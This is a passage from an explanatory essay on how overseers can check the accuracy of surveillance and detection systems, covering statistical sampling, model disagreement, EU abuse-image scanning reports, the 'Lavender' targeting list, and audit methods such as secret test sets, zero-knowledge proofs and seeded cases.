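The formula is also unreliable when correct hits are rare. If one hit in a sample of 100 is correct, the formula gives an interval for precision from about −1% to 3%, even though precision can't be negative. Other formulas, such as the Wilson interval, handle this case better. In the example with 10 million records, 90 of the 10,090 hits were correct, so a sample of 1,000 hits would contain about nine correct ones. The Wilson interval would then run from 0.5% to 1.7%. An overseer would learn that nearly all the hits are wrong, but could only estimate that between about 48 and 172 of the 10,090 are correct.

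### Misses among the records nobody opened

To estimate recall, somebody has to look at records that the system did not select. Lawyers do this when they search a company's files for a lawsuit, and call it an elusion test. They draw a random sample from the documents they plan to leave unread and count the relevant ones. Relativity's *Project Validation statistics*, the documentation of a widely used document review program, defines the elusion rate as the percentage of relevant documents in that sample. Recall follows from it:

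recall = relevant documents found / (relevant documents found + elusion rate × unread documents)

Suppose the lawyers have read 20,000 documents, marked 8,000 as relevant, and left 80,000 unread. A sample of 1,500 unread documents contains 15 relevant ones, an elusion rate of 1%. That suggests the lawyers missed 800 relevant documents, giving a recall of 8,000 / 8,800, or 91%. If they had found only 200 relevant documents, the same elusion rate would mean a recall of 20%. This is why *There is no one-size-fits-all sample size appropriate for TAR validation*, from ACEDS, a professional association for legal document search, calculates the sample size separately for each case. It uses the number of relevant documents found, the number left unread, the lowest acceptable recall and the expected elusion rate.

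An elusion test also leaves the reviewers' own markings unchecked. ACEDS's *The elusion illusion and the AI revolution* warns that the test can overestimate recall, and recommends sampling the documents that reviewers have already marked. If 2,000 of the 8,000 documents marked relevant were not relevant, and reviewers had wrongly rejected another 1,000 that were, the lawyers would have found 6,000 of 7,800 relevant documents. Recall would be 77% instead of 91%, even though the elusion sample was the same.

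When a sample contains no relevant records, statisticians use a simple rule, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). If a share p of the records is relevant, the chance of drawing n records without a relevant one is (1 − p)^n. The largest p for which this chance is at least 5% is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n. Finding no relevant records in 300 draws therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the share that is relevant.

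In the 10-million-record example, the model passed over 9,989,910 records, 10 of which were relevant. An inspector who draws 3,000 of these and finds nothing relevant can put an upper bound of 0.1% on the share that are relevant. But 0.1% of the unselected records is about 10,000, a hundred times the total number of relevant records, so as far as the inspector can tell, recall could be anywhere from under 1% to 100%. The sample would almost always contain no relevant records, because it has only a 0.3% chance of including any of the 10 that were missed. To rule out ten or more misses, the inspector would have to draw about 2.6 million records and find nothing relevant, which would take one analyst more than a hundred years at five minutes per record.

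Agencies can do better by sampling more heavily where misses are likely, which is called stratified sampling. Missed records often have scores just below the threshold. Suppose 20,000 unselected records scored between 0.60 and 0.80, and 8 of the 10 misses are among them. The inspector could spend all 3,000 draws there:

| | Draws from all unselected records | Draws from scores of 0.60 to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
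| Records that the sample represents | 9,989,910 | 20,000 |
| Chance of finding at least one miss | 0.3% | 73% |
| Upper bound on misses if none turns up | About 10,000 | 20 |
| Records about which it gives no information | 0 | 9,969,910 |

The second sample is far more useful for deciding whether to lower the threshold. But it does not bound the total number of misses unless the inspector assumes that records with very low scores are almost never relevant, and that assumption relies on the model being tested. A launderer with a new method may well get a score of 0.05, and the inspector would find him only by also sampling the lowest-scoring records.

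Lawyers face a similar problem in deciding when to stop reading. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) found that most stopping rules for one common type of computer-assisted review lack valid statistical guarantees, and they derived rules with valid guarantees that use a random sample. They also found that reading on after reaching the recall target is a major source of unnecessary cost. The sample must contain enough relevant documents for such rules to work. In a lawsuit where perhaps one document in twenty is relevant, a sample of 600 will contain about 30 relevant documents. If only one record in 100,000 is relevant, an agency would have to sample about 3 million records to get 30.

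### An average can hide a group

A system that sorts 95% of items correctly could be 95% accurate for everybody, or 97% accurate for nine tenths of the people and 77% accurate for the rest. In the second case, if 1,000 people had one item each, the system would make 27 errors among the 900 people in the majority and 23 among the 100 in the minority. The minority would suffer almost half the errors, and nobody could see this from the average.

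If a system is 95% accurate overall, its error rate for a group that makes up 10% of the items could be as high as 50%. If the group makes up 5% or less, the system could be wrong about every member. In general, a group's error rate can be as high as the overall error rate divided by the group's share of the items, up to a maximum of 100%.

An overseer can find such a group by measuring the system's accuracy on it separately, provided the sample includes enough of its members. In a random sample of 200 items, a group that makes up a tenth of the population contributes about 20. If the system gets 15 of them right, the 95% interval for its accuracy on the group runs from 53% to 89%. The overseer could instead draw all 200 items from the group, but only if the data record who belongs to it.

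The worst-served group may also be one that nobody has thought to name, such as traders who opened their accounts abroad. With 20 yes-or-no facts about each person, combining two facts at a time gives 760 groups. If an overseer tests all of them at the usual 5% level, about 38 will look unusual by chance alone. An overseer who finds a group that seems poorly served this way should draw a new sample from it before blaming the model.

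### Which average applies to this person?

The €9,400 deposit scored 0.87. Suppose the office has checked 1,000 earlier deposits with this score and found laundering in 870. The model is then calibrated at that score, meaning that the score matches the observed rate. Suppose also that the office found laundering in 570 of the 600 deposits from ordinary customers (95%) and in 300 of the 400 from travelling traders (75%).

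If the account holder is a trader, 75% seems a better figure than 87%, because it is based on more of what the office knows. But he may also have deposited the money on a market day, and of the 40 traders who did that, perhaps only 12, or 30%, were launderers. The office could keep adding facts until the group contained only this one deposit. That group's rate would be either 0% or 100%, and the office would have no earlier cases to estimate it from.

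Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The office can prefer narrower groups as long as they contain enough cases to measure, but it will still have a range of defensible figures and no single correct one. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) likewise notes that, for many individuals, the data used by a learned model do not determine a unique probability.

Calibration is also easier to achieve than it sounds. If 1% of all deposits involve laundering, a program that scores every deposit 0.01 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish any deposit from another.

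### Equally accurate models that disagree

If two models are equally accurate, it is natural to expect them to flag mostly the same people. They may not. Take 100 deposits, 25 of each kind in the earlier interaction example, and suppose that laundering occurs when an ordinary customer pays in far from home or a trader pays in near home. Here are four simple models, each of which an agency could build from a weighted sum of the two facts:

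| Model | Deposits it selects | Deposits it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A | All except ordinary customers near home | Traders far from home |
| B | Only traders near home | Ordinary customers far from home |
| C | Only ordinary customers far from home | Traders near home |
| D | All except traders far from home | Ordinary customers near home |

All four models classify 75 of the 100 deposits correctly, and no weighted sum can do better. Yet any two of them disagree on 50 deposits, and every customer is flagged by at least one model and cleared by another. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) uses data with this pattern to introduce two measures. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that would change if the agency switched to one competing model, here 50%. Ambiguity is the share of people whose result would change under at least one competing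 model, here 100%.

They then applied both measures to a public dataset on COMPAS, the program that estimates whether American defendants will reoffend. Starting from the most accurate simple model they could fit, they looked for alternatives at most one percentage point less accurate. One alternative changed the prediction for over 17% of the defendants, and 44% would have had a different prediction under at least one alternative. The 44% is a worst case because the method searches for a model that reverses each person's prediction, so routine retraining would not necessarily change the outcome for that many people.

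The more accurate two models are, the less often they can disagree. When they give opposite yes-or-no answers about an item, one of them must be wrong, so they can't disagree about more items than the total number of errors they make. If one is wrong about 3% of items and the other about 4%, they disagree about at most 7%.

That limit is not very reassuring when relevant items are rare. The model in the 10-million-record example makes 10,010 errors, counting false positives and misses. A second model with the same error counts could disagree with it on up to 20,020 records, or 0.2% of the total. An agency could truthfully report that the two models agree on 99.8% of all records even if they flag entirely different sets of 10,000 innocent people.

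In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2024), A. Feder Cooper and colleagues measured how often models disagree when no one is searching for a worst case. They trained many models on random resamples of the same data and calculated, for each person, how often two of those models would agree. If 90 out of 100 models flag someone, two models drawn at random agree about 82% of the time. If only 50 flag that person, two models agree about half the time, and the result depends on which resample the developer happened to use. Cooper and colleagues found such evenly split cases in commonly used datasets, including COMPAS, and proposed that a system abstain from deciding them.

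Later work has found the same problem in other fields. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that when doctors rely on a single medical model, some patients get diagnoses that depend on the random number used to start its training. The paper also suggests sending cases to a doctor when good models disagree on them.

In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, a language model that an agency might use to sort text, assign 1,200 questions from the British Parliament to 21 topics. She used eight reasonable setups and compared the model's labels with those of human coders. Accuracy varied only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions got different labels depending on the setup. Even five identical runs of one setup disagreed on 2.78% of labels on average.

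Yorke's results also show the limits of agreement as a test. On 191 questions, all eight setups gave the same label, but it differed from the human coders' label. When she kept only the questions on which all eight agreed, the main setup's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no label had changed. An agency could raise its published accuracy the same way, by excluding difficult cases.

Researchers are also trying to make models agree. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* notes that large disagreements can be tested. Suppose one model gives 1,000 deposits a 70% chance of laundering and another gives them 30%. If investigators find laundering in 500, both models were wrong on average, and their developers can correct both towards 50%. Repeating this for each large disagreement brings the models' predictions closer together and makes them more accurate. *Model Agreement via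 Anchoring* (2026) studies how to reduce disagreement between separately trained models in the first place. Agreement would remove one kind of arbitrariness, because the decision about the account holder would no longer depend on which model the office bought. But if the models agree on 50%, the office still doesn't know whether his deposit is one of the 500 that involved laundering.

### Is other evidence any different?

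Frederick Schauer, an American legal scholar, defends generalisations in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), arguing that evidence about individuals also depends on them. A witness who recognises a burglar is persuasive because witnesses are usually right, though even passport officers misjudge some faces. The depositor's six other accounts are suspicious only because few honest people open so many. An agency therefore has to rely on probabilities whenever it acts.

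Schauer is right that no evidence is free of generalisation, but some statistical evidence still seems inadequate for a verdict. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave an example in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A thousand people are watching a rodeo, but only 499 paid. The organisers sue one spectator and have no other evidence against him. The probability that he didn't pay is 50.1%, which just meets the "more likely than not" standard used by civil courts in many countries. Yet most people think he should win. If he lost, the organisers could sue the other 999 on the same evidence and collect money from everyone, including the 499 who had paid.

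The discomfort remains even when the probability is higher. If only ten people had paid, the probability that this man had not would be 99%, but the organisers would still know nothing about him except that he was there. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that a court needs evidence with a suitable causal connection to what the person did. Unlike the ticket count, a photograph of him climbing the fence has that connection, because his climbing produced it.

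David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a different test in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). Evidence is sensitive if it would probably have been different had the accusation been false. If the man had bought a ticket, the witness would probably not have reported seeing him climb in, but the ticket count would have been practically the same. They connect this to incentives, because if courts punish people on the basis of ticket counts, buying a ticket gives nobody much protection and people have less reason to buy one.

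A court that accepts only sensitive evidence may accept a witness who is right 70% of the time and reject a statistic that is right 99% of the time, which will lead to more mistakes. Someone who cares mainly about the number of wrong decisions will find that hard to accept, but someone who wants the law to give people a fair chance of avoiding punishment by behaving well may think it worthwhile.

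A learned model's score may or may not depend on what the account holder did. If the deposit scored 0.87 because of his postcode, the score would have been the same had he been innocent. If the score would have been much lower without the six other accounts, it depends on something he did. A reviewer can test this by changing those inputs and scoring the deposit again. The philosophers' dispute is about verdicts and penalties, so it applies much more to freezing the account than to opening the file.

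### Error rates for detecting child abuse images

Since 2021, temporary EU rules have let messaging and email companies scan private communications for child sexual abuse material if they choose to. Each company that does so must publish a yearly report with its error rates. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) collects the figures for 2023 and 2024 from the five companies that submitted reports:

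| Company | Error rate, 2023 | Error rate, 2024 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | Share of hash matches that human reviewers did not confirm |
| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Items restored after appeals, as a share of all items acted on |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Share of flagged cases in which moderators took no action |
| LinkedIn | 0% | 0% | Reversed account actions as a share of appeals (0 out of 0) |
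| Microsoft | None | None | Too little data to calculate a rate |

Google's and Yubo's error rates are not comparable. Google's rate measures how often a match with a known image was wrong. Yubo, a social app, measured nearly the same thing for new images and for grooming, meaning adults' attempts to win a child's trust for sexual purposes. Both are harder to detect than known images, so Yubo's higher rate doesn't show that it performs worse than Google.

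Meta's error rate counts only the decisions that users appealed successfully. In 2023 Meta acted on 3.6 million items, users appealed about 254,500 of those actions, and Meta restored about 11,600 items, or 0.32% of the total. Every action that went unappealed counts as correct, even if the user didn't appeal perhaps out of shame or because they didn't know they could. The true error rate could therefore be much higher. LinkedIn's 0% gives no information about its errors, because it comes from dividing zero by zero.

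The Commission concludes that human review "overwhelmingly" confirms what the tools flag. For the companies in its table, only Google's and Yubo's figures can support that conclusion, and Google flagged just 1,576 items in 2023. Nobody reported what share of Meta's 3.6 million items a human reviewer would have confirmed.

The report also cites a claim by Thorn, a child protection organisation, that its image classifier can run at 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". A false positive rate cannot be calculated from precision without a base rate, which here is the share of scanned images that show abuse. If the classifier finds 80% of abuse images, both figures hold only when about one scanned image in nine shows abuse. Microsoft identified abuse in 0.00027% of the items it processed. At that base rate, a false positive rate of 0.1% and a recall of 80% would give a precision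 of about 0.2%, or one correct hit in roughly 460. Thorn's 99% may be accurate for the images on which it tested the classifier, but a messaging service should not expect the same precision.

None of the five companies gave a figure for recall, though Google said it monitors recall. Help Net Security's *EU Parliament backs extension of CSAM detection rules until 2027* (2026) mentions an open letter in which more than 800 scientists and researchers argued that current tools produce too many false positives and false negatives to work reliably for hundreds of millions of users. The company reports can't confirm or refute the claim about false negatives.

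National figures are no more reliable. Poland told the Commission that it received 145 reports of suspected abuse in 2022, but the American clearing house that forwards most such reports counted 235,310 concerning Poland.

The Commission acknowledges that "the available data are insufficient" to say definitively whether the rules are proportionate, but says there are no indications that they aren't. The second statement adds little, because data this poor would be unlikely to show that the rules were disproportionate even if they were. The Commission has other reasons for supporting the scanning, since investigators identified thousands of children in the period and companies removed millions of images. Breyer, in *Chat control evaluation report*, calls it reckless to make the rules permanent based on such a report. This objection is sound, but the gaps in the data are equally poor evidence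 that scanning does not work.

Legislators renewed the rules without better figures. Help Net Security reported that the European Parliament voted in March 2026 to extend them to August 2027, but only for known images and material that users or trusted organisations had flagged. That extension never took effect, and the old rules lapsed on 3 April. The Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) records the adoption of a new regulation on 23 July. France complained in a statement that the regulation excludes encrypted communications, but consented so that reporting could resume. The new rules run until 3 April 2028, according to *EU reinstates temporary rules allowing online child abuse detection* (Bicer, 2026). Negotiators planned to conclude talks on a permanent law on 8 December 2026, but *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, a German news report from early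 that month, described this as far from certain.

### A filter for domestic messages

Germany's foreign intelligence service, the Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND), may intercept the communications of foreigners abroad under looser conditions than those of Germans or people in Germany. Both kinds of communication travel through the same cables, so the BND relies on automatic filters to separate them, using clues such as a telephone number's country code. In May 2020, the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) ruled that the law behind this surveillance was unconstitutional. The court accepted that no filter would remove every domestic message, but it held that the legislature had to require the best filtering that technology allows and that staff had to delete immediately any domestic messages they noticed later.

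An accuracy figure for such a filter means little unless the reader knows which messages it is a percentage of. Suppose a cable carries a million messages, of which 5% are domestic. A filter that misses a fifth of the domestic messages and makes no other mistakes classifies 99% of all messages correctly, but lets through 10,000 domestic ones. If "99%" instead means the share of domestic messages removed, the filter lets through 500.

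Counting the domestic messages that analysts find and delete would not show how well the filter works. An analyst notices a filter error only after a search term has selected the message and somebody has opened it. Most of the messages that wrongly pass the filter may never be opened, so a low count may mean either that the filter is good or that people checked few messages.

### A sample check on a list of targets

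*'Lavender'* (2024), an article by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, cites six Israeli intelligence officers on a program of that name used in the war in Gaza. They said it scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and at one stage marked about 37,000 as suspects. Intelligence staff reportedly checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and found that the program was right about 90% of them. The army then approved wide use of the lists. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

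If the account is accurate, the sample was a reasonable way to estimate the list's precision. For instance, if 270 of the 300 were correct, the 95% interval would be 86% to 93%. Among 37,000 people, that would mean about 2,600 to 5,100 belonged to neither group. The sample would not show which people these were, and a 20-second check that the target was male would clear hardly any of them.

Even the 90% figure depends on conditions that the article gives reason to doubt. One officer said that the number of targets varied with how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative, and a precision measured under one definition or threshold does not apply under another. If the staff who checked the sample relied on the same intelligence as the program, they would have repeated some of its errors. For example, if a fighter's phone had passed to his cousin, both the program and the staff could have identified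 the cousin as a fighter.

The Israeli army denied the central claim. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It described the program as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The two accounts disagree about whether anyone looked for independent grounds before a strike, which is the most important question for verification. The army has not published records of individual reviews that would let an outsider determine which account is correct.

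## How can an overseer test a system when only aggregate figures are available?

An agency can mislead its overseer with a yearly report in which every figure is true. It decides which cases to count, who judges them, what counts as an error and which months to include. Suppose the money-laundering office has had a bad year, with these results for its 8,000 flagged deposits:

| | January to June | July to December | Year |
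|---|---|---|---|
| Laundering | 2,600 | 1,400 | 4,000 |
| Innocent | 600 | 1,800 | 2,400 |
| Unresolved | 800 | 800 | 1,600 |

The office could report a precision of 50%, the share of all flagged deposits that involved laundering. If it left out the unresolved cases, the figure would be 63%, and for the first half of the year alone it would be 81%. It could also report that 70% of the deposits "did not prove innocent", or that 99% of its flags were correct, on the grounds that only 80 customers complained successfully. Meta used roughly this last method to calculate its error rate for abuse images.

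Even 50% may be too high, because the office's own investigators decided which deposits involved laundering, and they knew the model had flagged them.

An overseer can undo some of these choices by demanding fuller reports. To check the rest, the overseer needs access to the model, the reviewers' queue or the records themselves. Agencies are more reluctant to give that access.

### What a report should contain

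An overseer should ask for at least the following:

- the number of items assessed, hits, correct hits, errors and unresolved cases, because a percentage alone hides what the agency left out
- a confidence interval for every estimate, and an account of how the agency drew the sample
- the same counts for groups that the system may serve badly
- the number of hits that each reviewer approved and rejected
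- the model's version and threshold, with the date of every change

With these counts for each month, the overseer could calculate the office's 50% and see that the model got worse after June.

Yorke's experiment with GPT-4o shows why the model version matters. Yorke repeated one setup about five months after her main experiment, but she had used a general name for the model instead of a fixed version, so she could not tell how much of the variation came from the setups and how much from changes to the model. She had also lost the raw outputs of the first experiment along with the cloud environment that stored them. An agency that keeps only its totals will also be unable to recheck them.

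*Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) recommends reporting results separately for easy and hard cases, and for cases that do and do not resemble the training data. For a model trained on past smuggling arrests, the second comparison would give some idea of how it handles unfamiliar smuggling methods. The paper also recommends figures that reflect the real population, since precision depends on the base rate.

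Yorke proposes a short record that would also list the cases the agency excluded from its evaluation, the person responsible, the results that would trigger action, and anything the agency has not tested. She has not tested whether such records help. Many of the 37 British and EU documents she analysed require or recommend testing but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to the organisations. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to test against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, which would stop an office from choosing among five percentages afterwards. British rules on transparency records, by contrast, let public bodies omit the model's specification for some off-the-shelf products.

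An overseer can check a full report for consistency. If an office reports 8,000 hits, 5,000 approvals and 2,000 rejections, the overseer can ask what happened to the other 1,000 hits. But the overseer cannot tell from the report whether the investigators judged any deposit correctly, and a dishonest agency could invent figures that are consistent.

### When to suspend a system that is getting worse

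A yearly report may arrive months after a model has started to fail. An overseer can notice sooner by tracking a figure every month and agreeing in advance how far that figure may drop. This is meant to catch gradual change, which is called drift.

Say the office normally has a precision of 75% and investigates a random sample of 200 hits each month. Some months will look worse by chance. A common control limit is three standard errors below the normal value:

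limit = 0.75 − 3 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) = 0.75 − 0.092 = 0.658

The office would therefore suspend the system if 131 or fewer of the 200 hits were correct. To catch smaller declines, it could also suspend the system after two consecutive months with 137 or fewer, which is about two standard errors below normal. The two conditions together would work like this:

| True precision | Average time until suspension |
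|---|---|
| 75% (no change) | About 40 years |
| 70% | About 7 months |
| 65% | About 6 weeks |

The rule almost never suspends a system that is working normally, but it is slow to detect a small decline. A larger sample would reveal the decline sooner.

Suspension should mean that nobody acts on new hits. The model can keep scoring deposits so staff can find out what went wrong, while the office goes back to a written rule. The overseer should allow a restart only after a new sample gives a good result. Without a number agreed in advance, a manager can always ask to wait for another month's figures. The AI Act also requires users of high-risk systems to suspend them under certain risk conditions, but it sets no such figure.

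Investigating 200 deposits takes time, so the office may also want to track figures it can calculate the same day, such as the share of deposits flagged or the average score. A sudden rise might mean that the model has failed, or only that a bank has changed its forms. Shen and colleagues say that distinguishing relevant changes from irrelevant ones is an open problem. They also warn that monitoring many metrics produces false alarms. With 100 independent metrics, each with a 0.27% monthly chance of a false alarm, there would be at least one false alarm in about 24% of months.

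This monitoring can miss a serious failure. If launderers switch to a method that the model does not detect, precision may stay at 75% while recall falls sharply.

### Which uncertain items reach a person?

An agency may assure its overseer that people check every uncertain result. Yorke tested how much checking such a rule could require by marking every label with a score below 0.99 for hypothetical review in each of her eight setups. The share marked ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%, although the model, the questions and the threshold were the same.

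Much depends on how the agency extracts the score. GPT-4o writes text in small pieces and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Yorke took the highest probability among the valid topic codes at one position in the text. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, that position could come before the final answer, so the score might not measure confidence in the answer at all. In that setup, nearly every label scored close to 1, including those that human coders disagreed with. Applying her percentages to 1,200 questions gives these approximate numbers:

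| Setup | Labels sent to a person | Labels no person checks | Errors among unchecked labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 432 | 768 | 126 |
| Reasoning first | 11 | 1,189 | 372 |

The rule would send about two thirds of the errors to a reviewer in the standard setup, but almost none when the reasoning comes first. Yorke stresses that this result concerns one extraction procedure and does not show that reasoning makes models overconfident in general. No reviewers took part, so the experiment also can't show how many errors they would have corrected.

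A rule that sends items to reviewers only when the model's confidence is low will miss cases in which the model is wrong and confident. The error rate among unreviewed items is therefore more useful to an overseer than the number of items reviewed. The agency can estimate that rate by having people check a random sample of the unreviewed items.

### A test set that the operator never sees

An overseer who can run the model, or have the agency run it under supervision, can choose the test cases instead of accepting the agency's selection. The overseer could collect 500 deposits from closed laundering cases and 100,000 ordinary ones. If the model flags 400 of the laundering deposits and 100 of the ordinary ones, its recall is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 76% to 84%, and its false positive rate is 0.1%, with an interval of roughly 0.08% to 0.12%. The overseer can then combine these figures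 with the base rate of laundering among live deposits to estimate the model's precision in use.

The set needs that many ordinary deposits because false positives are rare. With only 2,000, the overseer would expect two false positives and could not tell a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%.

Keeping the test set secret matters a great deal. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues showed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) that a developer who knew the test data in advance could produce a model with over 99% accuracy on them and under 30% on new data from the same source. An honest agency can cause a milder version of this problem by adjusting its model after every test until the result improves.

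The agency should freeze the model before receiving any test items. If the agency runs the model on its own computers, it could keep copies of the items, so the overseer would need new ones for the next test. An overseer who runs the model on a separate machine can reuse the items, at least until they become outdated.

Deposits from closed cases also have a bias that secrecy doesn't remove, since they all come from launderers who were caught. A recall of 80% on those deposits may be a poor guide to recall on deposits from launderers who have never been caught. The test also covers only the model, so the overseer learns nothing about the people who review its hits.

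### Proving a figure without revealing the model

An agency may refuse to let an overseer run its model, for fear that criminals will learn to avoid it. Cryptographic methods could let the agency prove a performance figure while keeping the model secret. They work in roughly these steps:

1. The agency feeds the model's weights and a long random number into a function that returns a short string, and publishes the string. This is called a commitment. Nobody can recover the weights from it, and the agency cannot find a second model that fits the same string.
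2. The overseer sends the agency 2,000 test items with the correct answers.
3. The agency runs the model on them and counts the errors. If there are 100, the error rate is 100 / 2,000, or 5%.
4. The agency's computer produces a zero-knowledge proof of a precise statement, namely that it knows weights that fit the published string and make exactly 100 errors on these items.
5. The overseer's computer checks the proof without seeing the weights.

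To produce the proof, the computer breaks the calculation into simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, and links the hidden intermediate values mathematically. In many systems, the checker then poses random challenges that a false calculation would almost certainly fail. Random numbers mask the answers so that they reveal nothing about the weights. A sound system accepts true statements, almost always rejects false ones, and reveals only that the statement is true.

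The agency must commit to a model before the overseer sends the items, because otherwise it can build a model for that test. Luck and colleagues found that six of nine published schemes were at least partly vulnerable to developers who prepare their training data with the test in mind. The proofs in these schemes were technically valid, but each covered only the data in the audit.

The agency could also prove one model's error rate and then use a different model. To rule this out, it would have to attach to every score a proof that the committed model produced it.

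In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed that government authorities use commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to show that they had fixed a decision rule in advance and applied the same rule to everyone, without publishing the rule. Later systems extend the idea to learned models. In ZkAudit, described in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a developer commits to the training data and weights and proves that training on those data produced those weights. Auditors can later ask for a calculation over the hidden data and model, such as a count of training examples from a particular group. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies such proofs to large language models. The auditor sees the test texts, the commitment and the claimed result, while the weights and intermediate values stay secret.

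The main practical obstacle is the time and computing power these proofs require. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes working demonstrations for small models, but estimates that the largest models would need orders of magnitude more of both than is commercially viable. None of the four vendors it examined offers such proofs as a product. Proving how a model was trained is much harder still. A model that scores bank deposits may be far smaller than a large language model, and one proof for a test of 2,000 items takes much less work than a proof for each of 10 million records. An agency could therefore start with occasional tests.

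#### Adding up secret counts

Agencies that are willing to contribute to a national total but not to reveal their own figures can use secure computation to calculate it together. Suppose three offices have 12, 7 and 30 wrongful account freezes. Each office picks two random numbers, then chooses a third so that the last two digits of the three numbers' sum give its true count. The office with 12 freezes might use 55, 81 and 76, which add up to 212. It keeps the first number and sends one of the remaining two to each of the other offices.

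| | Secret count | Number that A receives or keeps | Number that B receives or keeps | Number that C receives or keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 12 | 55 | 81 | 76 |
| Office B | 7 | 20 | 64 | 23 |
| Office C | 30 | 91 | 8 | 31 |
| Last two digits of the sum | | 66 | 53 | 30 |

The offices publish only the bottom row, which adds up to 149. The last two digits, 49, are the correct total. Office A has seen only 20 from B and 91 from C, and it can't learn anything about their counts from those numbers. Two offices could still work together to find the third's count by subtracting their own counts from the total, so the method protects secrets better with more participants. A total of 100 or more would require keeping more than two digits.

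Jonathan Frankle and colleagues applied these tools to secret surveillance orders in American courts in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018). In their design, judges, investigators and companies publish commitments to their secret documents and prove that they have followed the required steps. The courts then calculate national totals together without revealing individual orders to each other or the public.

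#### Correct arithmetic on wrong labels

None of these methods can show whether the data are true. If investigators wrongly marked 200 innocent deposits as laundering, the agency could still produce a valid proof of a 5% error rate measured against those marks. If Office B enters 7 instead of 70, the three offices' total will be wrong even though they calculate it correctly. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) notes that establishing that the data are authentic requires other means, such as external authentication, trusted sources or additional proofs.

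A proof is therefore one piece of evidence for an audit, and *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) also presents it that way. It is most useful when an overseer already has good test data but cannot see the model.

### Seeded cases

A seeded case is an item with a known answer, hidden among real ones. Airports have long tested their baggage screeners this way. The X-ray system projects a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb onto the image of a passenger's bag, typically on 1–4% of bags. When a screener reports something suspicious, the system immediately shows whether the picture was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the picture, in case there is also a real weapon. At many airports, a screener who detects too few of the pictures has to retrain and pass a test before returning to the X-ray machine.

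Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed 1,199,838 planted threat images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Some images are much harder than others, so a screener's score depends partly on which ones they happen to see. Reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners, reached 0.7 after about 100 images if screeners missed more than a tenth of them on average.

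For decisions that affect an individual, the researchers recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9. They found that a standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, described how reliability grows:

new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of the original test and k is how many times longer the new test is. If 100 pictures give a reliability of 0.7, about 170 give 0.8 and about 390 give 0.9. At this airport's rate of 2.9%, a screener would have to check roughly 13,000 bags to see 390 planted pictures. An analyst who spends five minutes on each hit would need about 28 working weeks to review 13,000 hits. An agency judging its whole team could pool the results and finish much sooner.

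Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who detected more planted pictures did better in these tests. An earlier study they cite found a moderate correlation in one dataset and none in another. The new result is therefore valuable, though it comes from a single airport.

A planted picture can still be easier to detect than a real weapon. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had screeners rate 600 planted pictures from an airport where the average detection rate was 88%. About 34% of the pictures looked artificial or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of pictures projected onto loose items in a tray but only 8% of those projected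 onto bags.

The 88% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the chance of finding a real bomb. Air & Space's *Airport Security* describes a German study of covert inspections at Frankfurt airport, in which nearly half the bags containing a forbidden item got through. The study involved a different airport and a different kind of test, so the gap between the two figures does not measure how much easier planted pictures are to spot.

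A surveillance agency could add invented records to the data before the model runs, to learn how many the model selects, or to the reviewers' queue, to learn how well the reviewers judge them. London's police could use the second method to find out how often officers accept a lookalike. Their real alerts reveal little about this because so few are false. They should use recorded images or volunteers for the test, since an officer who accepted a planted match on the street could stop an innocent passer-by.

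The queue should contain planted relevant records and planted false hits. The overseer can then detect reviewers who reject everything, because they miss all the relevant records, and those who approve everything, because they accept all the false hits. Adding relevant records may also make reviewers less likely to stop looking, as people do when targets are rare. The agency has to keep a separate list of the planted records so that it can remove them before anyone freezes an account or adds an invented name to a watchlist.

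Reviewers may do worse on the model's real mistakes than on planted ones. Ghanem, writing about software, measures this with a coincident-failure ratio, which is the share of a program's own errors that a checker misses divided by the share of separately planted errors it misses. If reviewers accept 10% of planted false hits and 25% of the model's real ones, the ratio is 2.5, and the planted cases make the reviewers look much better than they are. To calculate the ratio, an overseer must first find out which real hits were false.

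### Random samples and blind review

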